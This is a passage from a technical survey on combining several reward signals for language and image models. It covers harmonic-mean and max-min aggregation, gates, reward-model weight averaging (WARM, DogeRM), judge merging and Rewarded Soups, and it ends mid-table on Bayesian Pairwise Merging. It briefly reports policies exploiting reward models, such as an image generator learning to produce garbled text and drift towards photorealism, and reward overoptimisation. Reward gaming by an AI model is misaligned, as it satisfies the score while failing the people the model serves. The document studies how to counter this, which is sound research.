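*Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches the weights of a population of fine-tuned policies and lets the user supply any utility function. For single tasks, the utility function was performance on a validation set, usually of 200 examples. The utility functions for the other experiments took more work to construct.

For a domain such as medicine or law, the utility function is the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, of a candidate's scores $a$ and $b$ on two chosen tasks. This penalises a model that does well on one task and badly on the other.

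For personal interests, 13 annotators named 16 topics, including electric vehicles and PhD applications. A Gemini model wrote 25 validation prompts and 25 test prompts for each topic. Another Gemini model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the utility function $f$ was based on its ratings of the answers to the 25 validation prompts. Its prompt included one good human-written answer for calibration. It gave each rating before the reason, so the written reason couldn't influence the rating. The annotators chose the topics, but $f$ contained no information about how any individual annotator wanted them handled.

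For general preferences, the utility was the score that the InternLM2-7B reward model gave to answers to 200 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. There were also "verbose" and "concise" versions, meant to stand for conflicting tastes. The main text says that Feng and colleagues trained two reward models for these, adapted from the general one. The appendix describes something simpler. They recorded the lengths of Gemma-7B's answers, located each new answer in that distribution, and averaged its percentile with the general reward model's score. If $L$ is the length percentile as a fraction and $G$ the general score, then

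$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(L + G), \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((1-L) + G\big), \qquad V + C = G + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $V$ is the verbose score and $C$ the concise score. The last equation makes it possible to check which account is right, because it should hold for any model scored in all three ways. One of the baselines is a plain average of the ten starting experts, so it is the same model whatever the utility function. Its test scores are 0.612 general, 0.572 verbose and 0.540 concise. The last two add up to 1.112, exactly 0.612 plus a half. A second baseline, trained once on all the data, matches to within rounding (0.946 against 0.945). Two separately trained reward models would almost never agree with the formula this closely, so the appendix evidently describes what produced the results.

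The search's best verbose model scored 0.770 on the test prompts, so by the formula its $L$ and $G$ added up to 1.54. No model in the comparison had a general score above 0.621, even when the search aimed for it directly. If the verbose model did no better than that, its answers averaged at least the 92nd percentile of length. On the same assumption, the concise model, which scored 0.639, gave answers that averaged at least about 66% of the way towards the short end. The search therefore did steer length in both directions. But length is a poor measure of thoroughness, and these results don't show that the search satisfied people who want thorough answers.

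### Choosing between the mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum

The verbose and concise scores are equal-weight sums, so a gain in length can make up for an equal loss in quality. Other rules restrict this compensation. Suppose three candidates have the following scores on two objectives.

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.30 | **0.600** | 0.450 | 0.30 |
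| B | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.575 | **0.574** | 0.55 |
| C | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.565 | 0.565 | **0.56** |

A has the highest mean, B the highest harmonic mean and C the highest minimum. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores on the two objectives, the harmonic mean equals the ordinary mean minus $(a-b)^2/(2(a+b))$, a penalty for imbalance. For A, this penalty is 0.15, and a small gain on the weaker objective raises the harmonic mean nine times as much as the same gain on the stronger one. The minimum depends only on the weaker objective.

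Unequal weights can also change the winner. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, C wins for $w$ below 1/3, B wins between 1/3 and about 0.45, and A wins above that. But some balanced candidates can't win a weighted sum under any weights. If three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the third never has the highest weighted sum, although it has the highest harmonic mean and the highest minimum.

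Now let the two scores belong to two different people. Each rule then assumes something about how their scores compare:

- The mean assumes that a gain of 0.1 is worth the same to both. Where each person's scale starts doesn't matter, since adding a constant to one person's scores raises every candidate equally. Stretching a scale does matter, and tripling the second person's scores makes the mean pick C.
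- The minimum assumes that levels are comparable, so that 0.30 for one person is worse than 0.56 for the other. Adding 0.4 to the second person's scores turns A into (0.90, 0.70), and the minimum picks A.
- The harmonic mean needs comparable units and a meaningful zero. Adding 5 to every score shrinks the penalty so much that A wins.

Bradley-Terry scores don't automatically satisfy any of these assumptions. Their zero point is arbitrary, which rules out the harmonic mean unless someone fixes a reference point. Their units depend on how consistently a person chooses. Someone who picks the preferred answer 90% of the time produces a score gap of 2.2, compared with 0.41 for someone who picks it 60% of the time. Adding the two people's scores gives the more consistent person over five times the influence, even if the other cares just as much and is only less careful. Task accuracies suit the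 harmonic mean better, although a model that guesses on a yes-or-no task scores about 0.5 rather than zero.

### Max-min and weighted sums

A weighted sum is easiest to justify for a single person with several criteria. The nurse's comparisons show how much brevity she will give up for accuracy, so her fitted weights have a clear meaning. For several people, the classic argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group would choose the option with the highest average utility. A sum also counts everyone's score, while the minimum rule counts only the lowest. The minimum rule chooses C over B, which lowers one person's score by 0.04 to raise the lowest score by 0.01, and it would still choose C if a thousand people each lost 0.04.

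*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues for the minimum when one model has to serve groups that disagree. It adopts the egalitarian rule from social choice theory and chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]$$

with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators wanted short answers and 45% wanted long ones. Suppose each person values the preferred kind at 1 and the other at 0, and the policy writes short answers with probability $p$. The population average, $0.45 + 0.10p$, is highest at $p = 1$, where the minority gets nothing. The max-min choice is $p = 0.5$. It lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.50 and raises the worst-off group from 0 to 0.50, which looks like a good trade if the values really are comparable.

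Max-min needs reliable group boundaries and a reward model for each group, and its result can depend on the group whose score is hardest to estimate. The result also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose a model scores 1 with one group and 0 with the other on half the prompts, and the reverse on the rest. The result is 0.5 if each group's scores are averaged first, but 0 if the minimum is taken prompt by prompt. *MPO* (2025) points out that max-min and weighted-sum training both take a lot of computation, because they need several reward models and reinforcement learning, and that competing objectives make training unstable. In a search, once the reward models exist, taking a minimum requires no more computation than taking a mean.

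Pooling everyone's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, so it is still a choice of aggregation rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that methods such as max-min make the rule more explicit, though it describes some of this work as not yet settled practice.

Recent work applies max-min while the model is writing, without changing any weights in the network. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each step as a game in which the policy chooses the next block of tokens and an opponent chooses the worst weighting of the objectives. Solving that game repeatedly is slow, and it ignores how much the user cares about each objective. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, address both problems by starting from the user's own preference weights $w_k^{\text{init}}$ and adjusting them with a formula:

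$$w_k = \frac{w_k^{\text{init}}\, e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{\text{init}}\, e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

Here $R_k$ is a running estimate of how well the answer so far satisfies preference $k$. It comes from comparing the model's token probabilities with and without an instruction to follow that preference. If two preferences start with equal weight and have running scores of 2 and 1, setting $\tau = 1$ changes their weights to 0.27 and 0.73, favouring the less satisfied preference. With $\tau = 10$, the weights change only slightly, to 0.475 and 0.525.

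The same idea gives a utility function for whole models. The quantity that these weights minimise has the value

$$f_\tau = -\tau \log \sum_k w_k^{\text{init}}\, e^{-R_k/\tau}$$

which approaches the weighted mean for large $\tau$ and the minimum for small $\tau$. With equal starting weights and the scores in the table, it picks A at $\tau = 10$, B at $\tau = 0.2$ and C at $\tau = 0.01$. A developer can therefore choose how strongly to protect the worst-served objective instead of choosing between two extremes.

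The benefit looks modest so far. Luo, Vu and colleagues tested MATO on 945 queries with four preferences each, with GPT-4o rating every preference from 1 to 5. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score for the worst-served preference was 3.42, against 3.39 for the best competing method and 3.23 for simply listing the preferences in the prompt. The lead was larger on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at 2.25 against 2.11. Removing the reweighting from MATO on a small Qwen model lowered the score for the worst-served preference from 1.87 to 1.80 and the overall average from 2.99 to 2.88. The reweighting therefore seems to help, but it doesn't especially help the worst-served preference, which it is meant to protect. One possible reason is that the running scores come from different instructions, so a score of 2 for humour may not mean the same level of satisfaction as a score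 of 2 for brevity.

### Gates and vetoes

None of the rules above guarantees a minimum standard. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, gives an example in which safety is one of five standardised rewards. A conversation that scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule could rank above a safe conversation that scores 5. A hard gate prevents this by rejecting any candidate below a threshold and ranking the rest on the remaining objectives. If the second objective in the table must reach 0.50, B wins. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 lets A win, and raising it to 0.56 leaves only C. A gate needs no exchange rate between the objectives, but the choice of threshold can still decide the winner. If every starting expert fails, the search needs another way to tell which ones are closest to passing.

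Liu and colleagues found a second reason to use gates. When one objective is much easier than another, a policy in training may keep improving on the easy one even if the hard one has a larger weight. They instead give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold, for instance by rewarding a short solution only if it is correct. This gave better results on the prioritised objective than increasing its weight.

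*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses gates more narrowly. It standardises and adds three rewards for an image: a preference score trained on human votes, a score for including what the prompt requested, and a score for leaving out unwanted additions. The third counts only if a classifier labels the prompt as calling for strict adherence, since extra flowers may be welcome in an Impressionist painting of a country road. This gate raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 60.5% to 64.2% with the researchers' own preference model, and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore, a public preference model.

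They also built detectors for garbled text and a drift towards photorealism, two faults that the policy had learned to exploit. A detected fault cancels any positive preference score but leaves a negative one unchanged, so avoiding the fault earns no bonus. This one-sided veto reached 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when the detectors' outputs were added as another reward. The veto is weaker than a hard gate because a faulty image can still outscore a faultless one. For example, a faulty image with standardised scores of 1.5 for preference and 1.0 for requested content keeps a total of 1.0, which beats a faultless image with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, a total of 0.7.

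The comparison shows that adding the detectors as a reward was harmful, but not that the veto improved overall quality, because the same recipe without detectors reached 64.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run and uses the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the prompts used for the comparison, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

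## Merging reward models

The utility functions above treat the reward model as fixed, but a developer who has several reward models can average their weights to make a new one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) describe their method as the first to use weight averaging for reward models. They wanted a reward model that would be harder for a policy to exploit, rather than one that suits a particular person.

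### Averaging several training runs

The method trains $M$ reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained language model. The runs differ in data order, and slightly in learning rate and dropout. Some also start from different checkpoints of an earlier round of fine-tuning. The final reward model uses the plain average of the $M$ models' weights.

The usual alternative to averaging the weights is an ensemble, which runs all $M$ models and averages their scores. If the models are close together in weight space, the two methods give nearly the same score, because the score changes almost linearly with small changes in the weights. But the ensemble needs $M$ passes per answer, while the averaged model needs one.

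Averaging is meant to help with two problems. The first is that as a policy trains, its answers look less and less like those in the reward model's training data. Separately trained reward models make partly different errors on such answers, so averaging cancels some of them. The second is label noise, because annotators make mistakes that a reward model can memorise.

Ramé and colleagues give a simplified argument for why averaging weights should handle label noise better than an ensemble. Suppose each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. To affect the score, the network has to detect the feature and the scoring layer has to give it weight, so its contribution is a product. An ensemble multiplies within each run and then averages. Weight averaging averages both factors first and then multiplies. With many runs, the feature's share of its full contribution is

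$$\text{ensemble: } p_j \qquad\qquad \text{weight average: } p_j^2$$

A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps 81% of its contribution in the weight average, while one that 20% of runs learn keeps 4%. The common feature therefore counts about 20 times as much as the rare one, compared with 4.5 times in the ensemble. This is an improvement if memorised mistakes are rare features and real signs of quality are common. But if every run learns to reward length, $p_j$ is 1 and averaging the weights does not reduce that feature's contribution, as the researchers acknowledge.

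To test the argument, researchers swapped 25% of the training labels. Averages of two models reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than ensembles did, and were more accurate on summaries written by unfamiliar models. But both still showed considerable memorisation, agreeing with roughly 45% to 49% of the swapped labels. A model with no memorisation would probably have agreed with only about 23%, since accuracy on held-out data was about 77%.

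The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. A large PaLM model labelled the comparisons, and much smaller PaLM models served as reward models. The researchers then trained one policy with an average of six reward models and another with the best single reward model. The first policy's summaries won 79.4% of comparisons with the second's. The researchers used the PaLM labeller as the judge and did not ask people which summaries they preferred. Because that labeller had also supplied the training labels, the result shows that averaging captured the labeller's preferences better.

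The 79.4% figure also comes from comparing six reward models with one, so it doesn't show that averaging weights beats averaging scores. To limit computation, the researchers averaged the scores of only two models. Averaging two models' weights did better than averaging their scores when a larger, separately pretrained reward model scored the policies. The larger model's scores rose during training and later collapsed, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Averaging the weights of more models delayed the collapse. Going from six models to ten delayed it further but didn't raise the peak score, possibly because the extra four were less accurate.

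Averaging hardly changed how well the reward models ranked fixed answers. In the tests with two models and clean labels, single models, ensembles and averages all had accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging helped much more when a policy was trained against the scores, which fits the earlier finding that ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning.

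### Adding domain knowledge

Averaging reward models trained on the same comparisons doesn't add new knowledge. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead merged a reward model with language models that had been fine-tuned for maths or code but not trained as reward models. Preference data in specialist domains requires expert annotators, whereas fine-tuned domain models are often free to download.

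All the models came from Llama-2 7B, so their transformer layers matched and the merge could interpolate them directly:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, follow the same rule for tokens that both models have. If only one model has a token, the merged model copies that model's embedding. The output layers don't match, so the merged model keeps the reward model's scoring layer and discards the domain model's output layer.

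The only value left to choose is $\lambda$. Lin and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommend 0.2 to 0.5. The results below use 0.35.

| Reward model | Maths | Code | Hard chat | GSM8K, best of 16 | MBPP, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 reward model | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 35.3 | 17.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 40.7 | – |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 40.5 | – |
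| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | – | 17.2 |

(The first three columns are accuracies on the original RewardBench. The last two give the share of school maths problems and short programming tasks solved when the reward model picks one of 16 answers.)

Merging the reward model with the maths models raised its maths accuracy by 11.4 and 17.0 points. MetaMath, a maths model, also raised code accuracy slightly more than the code model did, so part of the gain may come from general reasoning skill rather than domain knowledge. Merging lowered accuracy by two to three points on hard chat questions and about one point on safety. The original reward model was already below 50% on both, worse than guessing between two answers.

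The gains in answer selection were smaller. The maths merges raised the share of GSM8K problems solved by about five percentage points, and the code merge didn't solve any more of the MBPP tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to a lack of correct answers, since better selection can't help when few of the 16 candidate answers are correct. Merging raised a Mistral reward model's maths accuracy from 55% to 85%, but the share of GSM8K problems solved rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Lin and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of the merged models.

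They tested whether a small set of labelled comparisons is more useful for training the reward model or for choosing $\lambda$. Fine-tuning the reward model on the maths comparisons from another benchmark, Auto-J Eval, left its RewardBench maths accuracy almost unchanged at 68.7%. Choosing $\lambda$ needs far less data because it is a single number.

Accuracy falls at large $\lambda$, when most of the weights come from the domain model. One likely reason is that the scoring layer was trained on the reward model's internal features, but at $\lambda = 1$ it receives the domain model's features instead. Merging also changes the scale of the scores. As $\lambda$ rose, the score gap between good and bad answers widened then narrowed for maths, but narrowed throughout for code. A developer therefore needs to standardise a merged reward again before adding it to other rewards.

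### Merging two kinds of judge

The methods above merge scalar reward models, but developers can also merge LLM judges. A pointwise judge decides whether a single answer meets a criterion, and a pairwise judge decides which of two answers does. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trained a LoRA adapter of each kind on Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, including factual correctness and the absence of criminal content, and merged each pair. It also trained a single adapter on both pointwise and pairwise data. All the results come from pointwise judging.

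| Weight on the pointwise judge | Average score | Straight line between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pairwise judge alone) | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| 0.50 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| 0.75 | 86.6 | 84.9 |
| 1 (pointwise judge alone) | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Joint training | 90.4 | – |

(Scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both possible verdicts.)

Ramé and colleagues justify weight averaging by observing that a merged model is at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of its parents' accuracies. Every merged judge likewise scores above the straight line between its parents' scores, but on average the merged judges are worse than the pointwise judge alone. With the best weight picked for each criterion, merging beat the pointwise judge on two of the six criteria, but joint training beat merging on all six.

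Zangooei and colleagues explain the advantage of joint training by the curvature of the two losses. In a single direction in weight space, let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the best values for the pointwise and pairwise losses, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their curvatures. If a share $w$ of the data is pointwise, joint training settles at

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w h_1 \theta_1 + (1-w) h_2 \theta_2}{w h_1 + (1-w) h_2}$$

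Suppose $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 1$ and the data are split equally. Joint training gives 0.1 in a direction where the pointwise loss curves nine times as sharply as the pairwise loss, and 0.9 in a direction where the reverse is true. An equal merge gives 0.5 in both directions, so it matches joint training only when the curvatures are equal.

Merging can still help by cancelling errors. If two judges have independent errors, an equal average halves the variance. But it also moves the pointwise judge away from its own optimum, and more data doesn't remove that cost. Let $\kappa$ be the amount of error that averaging can cancel, divided by the cost of moving. The best weight on the pointwise judge is then

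$$\lambda^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

When both models have the same optimum, moving from one toward the other does no harm, $\kappa$ is infinite and equal averaging is best. The averaged reward models for Reddit summaries are close to this case because they all learned from the same comparisons. When $\kappa$ is near zero, it is best to merge very little. A weight of 0.75 gave worse results on average, which by the same analysis implies that the best weight was above 0.875, a range the researchers didn't test.

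Prometheus 2, an open judge from 2024, gave the opposite result, with merging outperforming joint training. Zangooei and colleagues point out that Prometheus 2 used two separate datasets, which keeps the judges' errors more independent. They built their own pairwise data from the pointwise items by having a language model answer the same question with a response that should receive the opposite verdict. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with separate datasets. They also used one training seed per condition, so the variation they report comes only from repeated runs of the finished judges.

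### Averaging LoRA updates or their factors

Since a LoRA adapter's update is the product $BA$, there are two ways to average a pair of adapters. Averaging the full updates at $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps half of each:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}B_1A_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_2A_2$$

Averaging the factors first and then multiplying gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}B_1A_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}B_2A_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}B_1A_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}B_2A_1$$

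Averaging the adapters' $A$ and $B$ matrices separately keeps a quarter of each update and adds two cross terms, also scaled by a quarter. Each cross term pairs one adapter's $B$ with the other's $A$, a combination that neither training run produced.

The difference is easy to see when each matrix is a single number. Suppose the first adapter has $B = 2$ and $A = 3$, so its update is 6, and the second has $B = 1$ and $A = 4$, so its update is 4. The average update is 5. Averaging the factors gives 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, which is close. But the second adapter could also produce its update of 4 with $B = -1$ and $A = -4$. Averaging the factors then gives 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, although neither adapter's behaviour has changed.

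The quarters come from the same arithmetic as the squared probabilities in the label-noise argument. If both adapters have identical factors, the four quarters add up to the whole update. If something appears in only one adapter, only a quarter of it remains, apart from the cross terms. This reduction is useful in the label-noise argument because the same feature occupies the same place in every run. LoRA factors may not line up this way, because many pairs of $B$ and $A$ give the same product.

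Zangooei and colleagues merged the full updates, so cross terms don't explain their results. They used a variant, DARE, which in their experiments randomly drops a tenth of each update's entries and scales up the rest. A plain average of updates can also be stored as an adapter. Placing $\tfrac{1}{2}B_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}B_2$ side by side, and stacking $A_1$ on $A_2$, gives exactly the average update. The inner dimension doubles, so two adapters of dimension 16 become one of dimension 32.

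### Interpolating back towards the base model

Fine-tuning on preferences can also damage abilities that a reward model needs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found this in models that score how well an image matches a prompt. Their base model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that can read images. Preference training raised its accuracy at predicting human preferences between images from 55.3% to 66.3%, but lowered its accuracy on visual questions, such as how many objects a picture contains, from 85.4% to 78.4%.

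In a closely related training run, Su and colleagues tried to recover the lost ability by interpolating between the two sets of weights, with the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. Preference accuracy lay above the straight line between the endpoints but was highest with no merging. Visual accuracy fell below the corresponding line and was especially poor at small $\lambda$, where the weights are closest to those of the better visual model.

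The researchers reason that the straight-line property applies to the fine-tuning task and need not hold for other abilities. The scoring layer may also be partly responsible. It came from the fine-tuned model, so at small $\lambda$ it received features unlike those it had been trained on. The same mismatch could explain why the maths and code merges fail at large $\lambda$, where most of the weights again come from the model without a scoring layer.

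As with the judges, mixing the training data worked better than merging the weights. Su and colleagues turned visual questions into preference pairs, each with one image, a correct caption and an incorrect one, and trained on these alongside the human comparisons. Preference accuracy stayed at 66.3% and visual accuracy rose to 85.3%. They then trained an image generator against the reward models' scores. With the preference-only reward model, the generator's accuracy on a prompt-following test fell from about 46% to 39%. With the mixed-data model it reached 61.5%, although both reward models predicted human preferences equally well.

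### Merging for different users

None of these four studies merged reward models that represent different users or groups. Ramé and colleagues suggest training reward models on different clusters of annotators and interpolating them with unequal weights to produce personalised policies, but they didn't test the idea. The gains in robustness and domain skill are not direct evidence that merging would work for diverse preferences.

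The mechanism that suppresses label noise could be a disadvantage when merging models of different groups' preferences. Suppose one group's reward model rewards brevity and another's does not. By the simplified argument, an equal merge keeps a quarter of the first model's reward for brevity, while an ensemble keeps half. Raising that model's mixing coefficient to 0.8 keeps 0.64 of its distinctive features and 0.04 of the other model's, a ratio of 16 to 1 rather than the intended 4 to 1. A mixing coefficient therefore may not match how much a user cares about something.

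The shared-basis methods described earlier avoid this problem when they combine only linear scoring layers on one frozen network. Merging whole networks could in principle capture more, but a weighted sum of two separate reward models' scores is an obvious baseline. It doesn't require the models to be close in weight space, although it takes two passes per answer.

Choosing the coefficient for one person is also harder than choosing it for maths. The nurse's brevity and accuracy models could be merged at the same 21 values and tested on her own comparisons. If she supplies 50 comparisons, each one changes the measured accuracy by two percentage points. A 17-point gain like the one in maths would be easy to see, but personalisation has added only about one point for real annotators, which is less than the effect of a single comparison.

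Most of the work that Lin and colleagues cite on merging models for user preferences interpolates models fine-tuned on different rewards, as *Rewarded Soups* (2023) does with policies. Ramé and colleagues note that with DPO, averaging the implicit reward models is the same as averaging the policies.

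## Choosing mixing coefficients for models trained on different rewards

Averaging the weights of several reward models gives a better scorer, and the same method can also produce the model that writes the answers. In that case, the experts are policies, each trained on a different reward, and the reward models stay frozen. The remaining choice is how much of each policy to include in the mix for a particular user.

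### One policy per reward

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Rewarded soups*. Starting from one language model, they run reinforcement learning separately for each reward to get one expert policy per reward. A user's model is a weighted average of these experts, with nonnegative mixing coefficients. The developer can set the coefficients equal to the user's preference weights, or try several sets on validation prompts and keep the best.

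The older alternative to Rewarded Soups is to add up the rewards using the preference weights and train a policy on the total. This optimizes the desired objective directly but needs a training run for every set of preference weights. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, covering every combination takes 11 runs for two rewards and 1,001 for five. Rewarded Soups needs one run per reward.

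Merging policies takes less compute and loses no performance if the merged policies cover the Pareto front. A policy is on this front if the same training procedure could not produce another policy that scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Ramé and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that a merged policy scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of its parents' scores. The second is the condition above, that the merged policies cover the whole front.

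The first hypothesis can hold without the second. Suppose two experts score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on brevity and accuracy, and their equal merge scores (0.55, 0.55). The merge beats the parents' average of (0.5, 0.5), but it isn't on the Pareto front if training on the summed rewards would give (0.7, 0.7). If the second hypothesis holds, some set of mixing coefficients maximises each weighted sum of the rewards. The proof shows only that these coefficients exist, and they may differ from the preference weights.

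The original language experiments used LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters, usually with two reward models at a time. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factuality. The merged policies traced a curve similar in shape to that of a series of directly trained policies. Ramé and colleagues measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news, merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and direct training 1.186. The two methods performed equally well in image captioning. Merging did better in image generation, while a directly trained policy was slightly better at making a simulated humanoid walk.

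These results established the method, but the models are old, and the language experiments used reward models, not people, to judge the answers. The tests with four or five rewards used only equal coefficients, so they give little evidence of how well unequal coefficients work with many experts.

### When preference weights are good coefficients

Ramé and colleagues found that, for two captioning metrics, coefficients equal to the preference weights were close to the best. Whether this holds elsewhere depends on how quickly each reward falls as the model moves away from that reward's expert. If each reward is highest at its own expert and falls off quadratically, the earlier formula for joint training of two judges applies, with preference weights in place of shares of the data. Each expert's best coefficient is then proportional to its preference weight times the steepness of its reward.

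If all the rewards fall equally steeply, the best mixing coefficients are the preference weights. But if the brevity reward falls nine times as steeply as the accuracy reward, a nurse who cares equally about both needs a coefficient of 0.9 on the model trained for brevity.

Sometimes no mixing coefficients can match the results of joint training. In the earlier example of two judges, joint training settled at 0.1 in one direction of weight space and 0.9 in another, because each loss was steep in a different direction. A merged model must take the same value in both directions, so the best merge falls 1.25 short of each reward's maximum, while joint training falls only 0.45 short. Ramé and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately for quadratic rewards whose curvatures share the same axes, and they consider this assumption reasonable while the experts stay close together.

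If each reward changes linearly with $\lambda$, a single expert is best unless the user's weights are equal. Suppose each reward falls from 1 at its own expert to 0 at the other. A user with preference weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then gets a total reward of $0.6\lambda + 0.4(1-\lambda)$, which is highest at $\lambda = 1$. The first expert alone scores 0.60, while the merge that follows the user's weights ($\lambda = 0.6$) scores 0.52.

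### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

Few people could say how much they care about each of 29 qualities, but most can choose between two answers. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses such choices to set the coefficients. Unlike LoRe and PReF, its method uses rewards that the developer defined in advance, so it needs comparisons from only one user.

The first step turns each comparison into a list of reward differences. The method scores both answers on every reward, standardises the scores, subtracts one answer's scores from the other's, and divides by the largest difference:

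$$d = \frac{\tilde r(x, y_A) - \tilde r(x, y_B)}{\max_t \lvert \tilde r_t(x, y_A) - \tilde r_t(x, y_B) \rvert}$$

If answer A scores 2.0 higher than answer B on brevity and 0.5 lower on accuracy, the contrast $d$ is (1, −0.25). A pair with differences of 0.2 and −0.05 has the same contrast, so the method treats a barely noticeable difference the same as an obvious one.

The second step is a Bradley-Terry model with a temperature $\tau$:

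$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\tau}\right)$$

$w$ holds the user's preference weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. With weights of 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on accuracy, $w \cdot d$ is 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125. The user then picks A 62% of the time at $\tau = 0.25$ and 52% at $\tau = 2$. Since $w \cdot d$ lies between −1 and 1, a model with no temperature could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence. Inferring $\tau$ lets the model fit both consistent and erratic users.

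The third step sets a prior, the distribution of weights assumed before any choices are observed. Shen and colleagues use a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which gives every reward the same expected weight. Its one parameter controls how much the weights tend to differ from one another. The prior for $\tau$ has a median of 2. At that temperature, users make the expected choice only 62% of the time on even the most one-sided pair, so the prior assumes that users are rather unreliable.

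Finally, the method combines the prior with the observed choices and uses the mean of the resulting posterior distribution as the mixing coefficients. Suppose there are two rewards, a flat prior and a fixed temperature of 0.5, and the user's only choice is A, with a contrast of (1, −1). The mean of the first weight rises from 0.50 to 0.64. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and uses the weights that best explain the choices, would be 1. With no comparisons, Bayesian Pairwise Merging returns the equal merge. Adding a new user requires some sampling on CPUs but no training.

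### What the comparisons leave open

The choices affect the posterior only through $w \cdot d / \tau$, so they can't distinguish between combinations of weights and temperature that give the same value for every pair. Suppose the rewards are brevity, accuracy and warmth, and the two answers in every pair are equally warm. One user has weights of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and a temperature of 0.5. Another has weights of (0.25, 0.15, 0.60) and a temperature of 0.25. Their choice probabilities are identical for every pair, although warmth is the least important reward to the first user and the most important to the second. The comparisons can show that both users weight brevity and accuracy in a ratio of 5 to 3, but the estimate for warmth has to come from the priors.

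The same thing happens when two rewards always move together. If every difference in accuracy between two answers comes with an equal difference in warmth, the choices determine only the sum of the two weights. This is a practical concern for the radiology library below, which includes ten measures of text similarity.

Shen and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given temperature, the likelihood depends only on the part of $w$ in the span of the contrasts, and $n$ comparisons span at most $n$ directions. Because the weights sum to one, 29 rewards leave 28 directions to learn, so ten comparisons give no direct evidence about at least 18. Even a hundred comparisons may not cover all 28 if the pairs keep differing in the same ways. A developer would learn more by showing pairs that differ in new ways than by simply collecting more comparisons.

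### Results with simulated users

Shen and colleagues trained 29 expert models for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories, using base models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Language models simulated the 19 users. Most users had a written description, such as a ward clinician who dislikes omissions or an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion first. The same language model with the same description supplied the comparisons and later judged the outputs on new inputs.

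The table shows how often Bayesian Pairwise Merging beat each alternative, first with 100 comparisons per user and then with 500. These decided win rates exclude ties and cases where the judge changed its verdict when the two outputs swapped places.

| Alternative | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of all experts | 91.7, 88.4 | 77.1, 78.7 | 64.3, 76.1 |
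| Base model without experts | 76.8, 76.7 | 74.6, 76.4 | 71.3, 81.4 |
| Best of eight answers from the equal merge | 82.5, 85.1 | 67.6, 69.4 | 56.8, 67.1 |
| Coefficients guessed from the user's description | 59.6, 81.9 | 72.0, 76.2 | 58.9, 72.4 |
| Equal merge, prompted with principles inferred from the choices | 74.4, 88.6 | 48.2, 59.5 | 44.0, 52.6 |
| Maximum-likelihood coefficients | 28.4, 43.9 | 44.7, 45.4 | 43.4, 46.3 |
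| DPO training for each user | 37.9, 57.6 | 7.9, 16.0 | 36.1, 49.0 |

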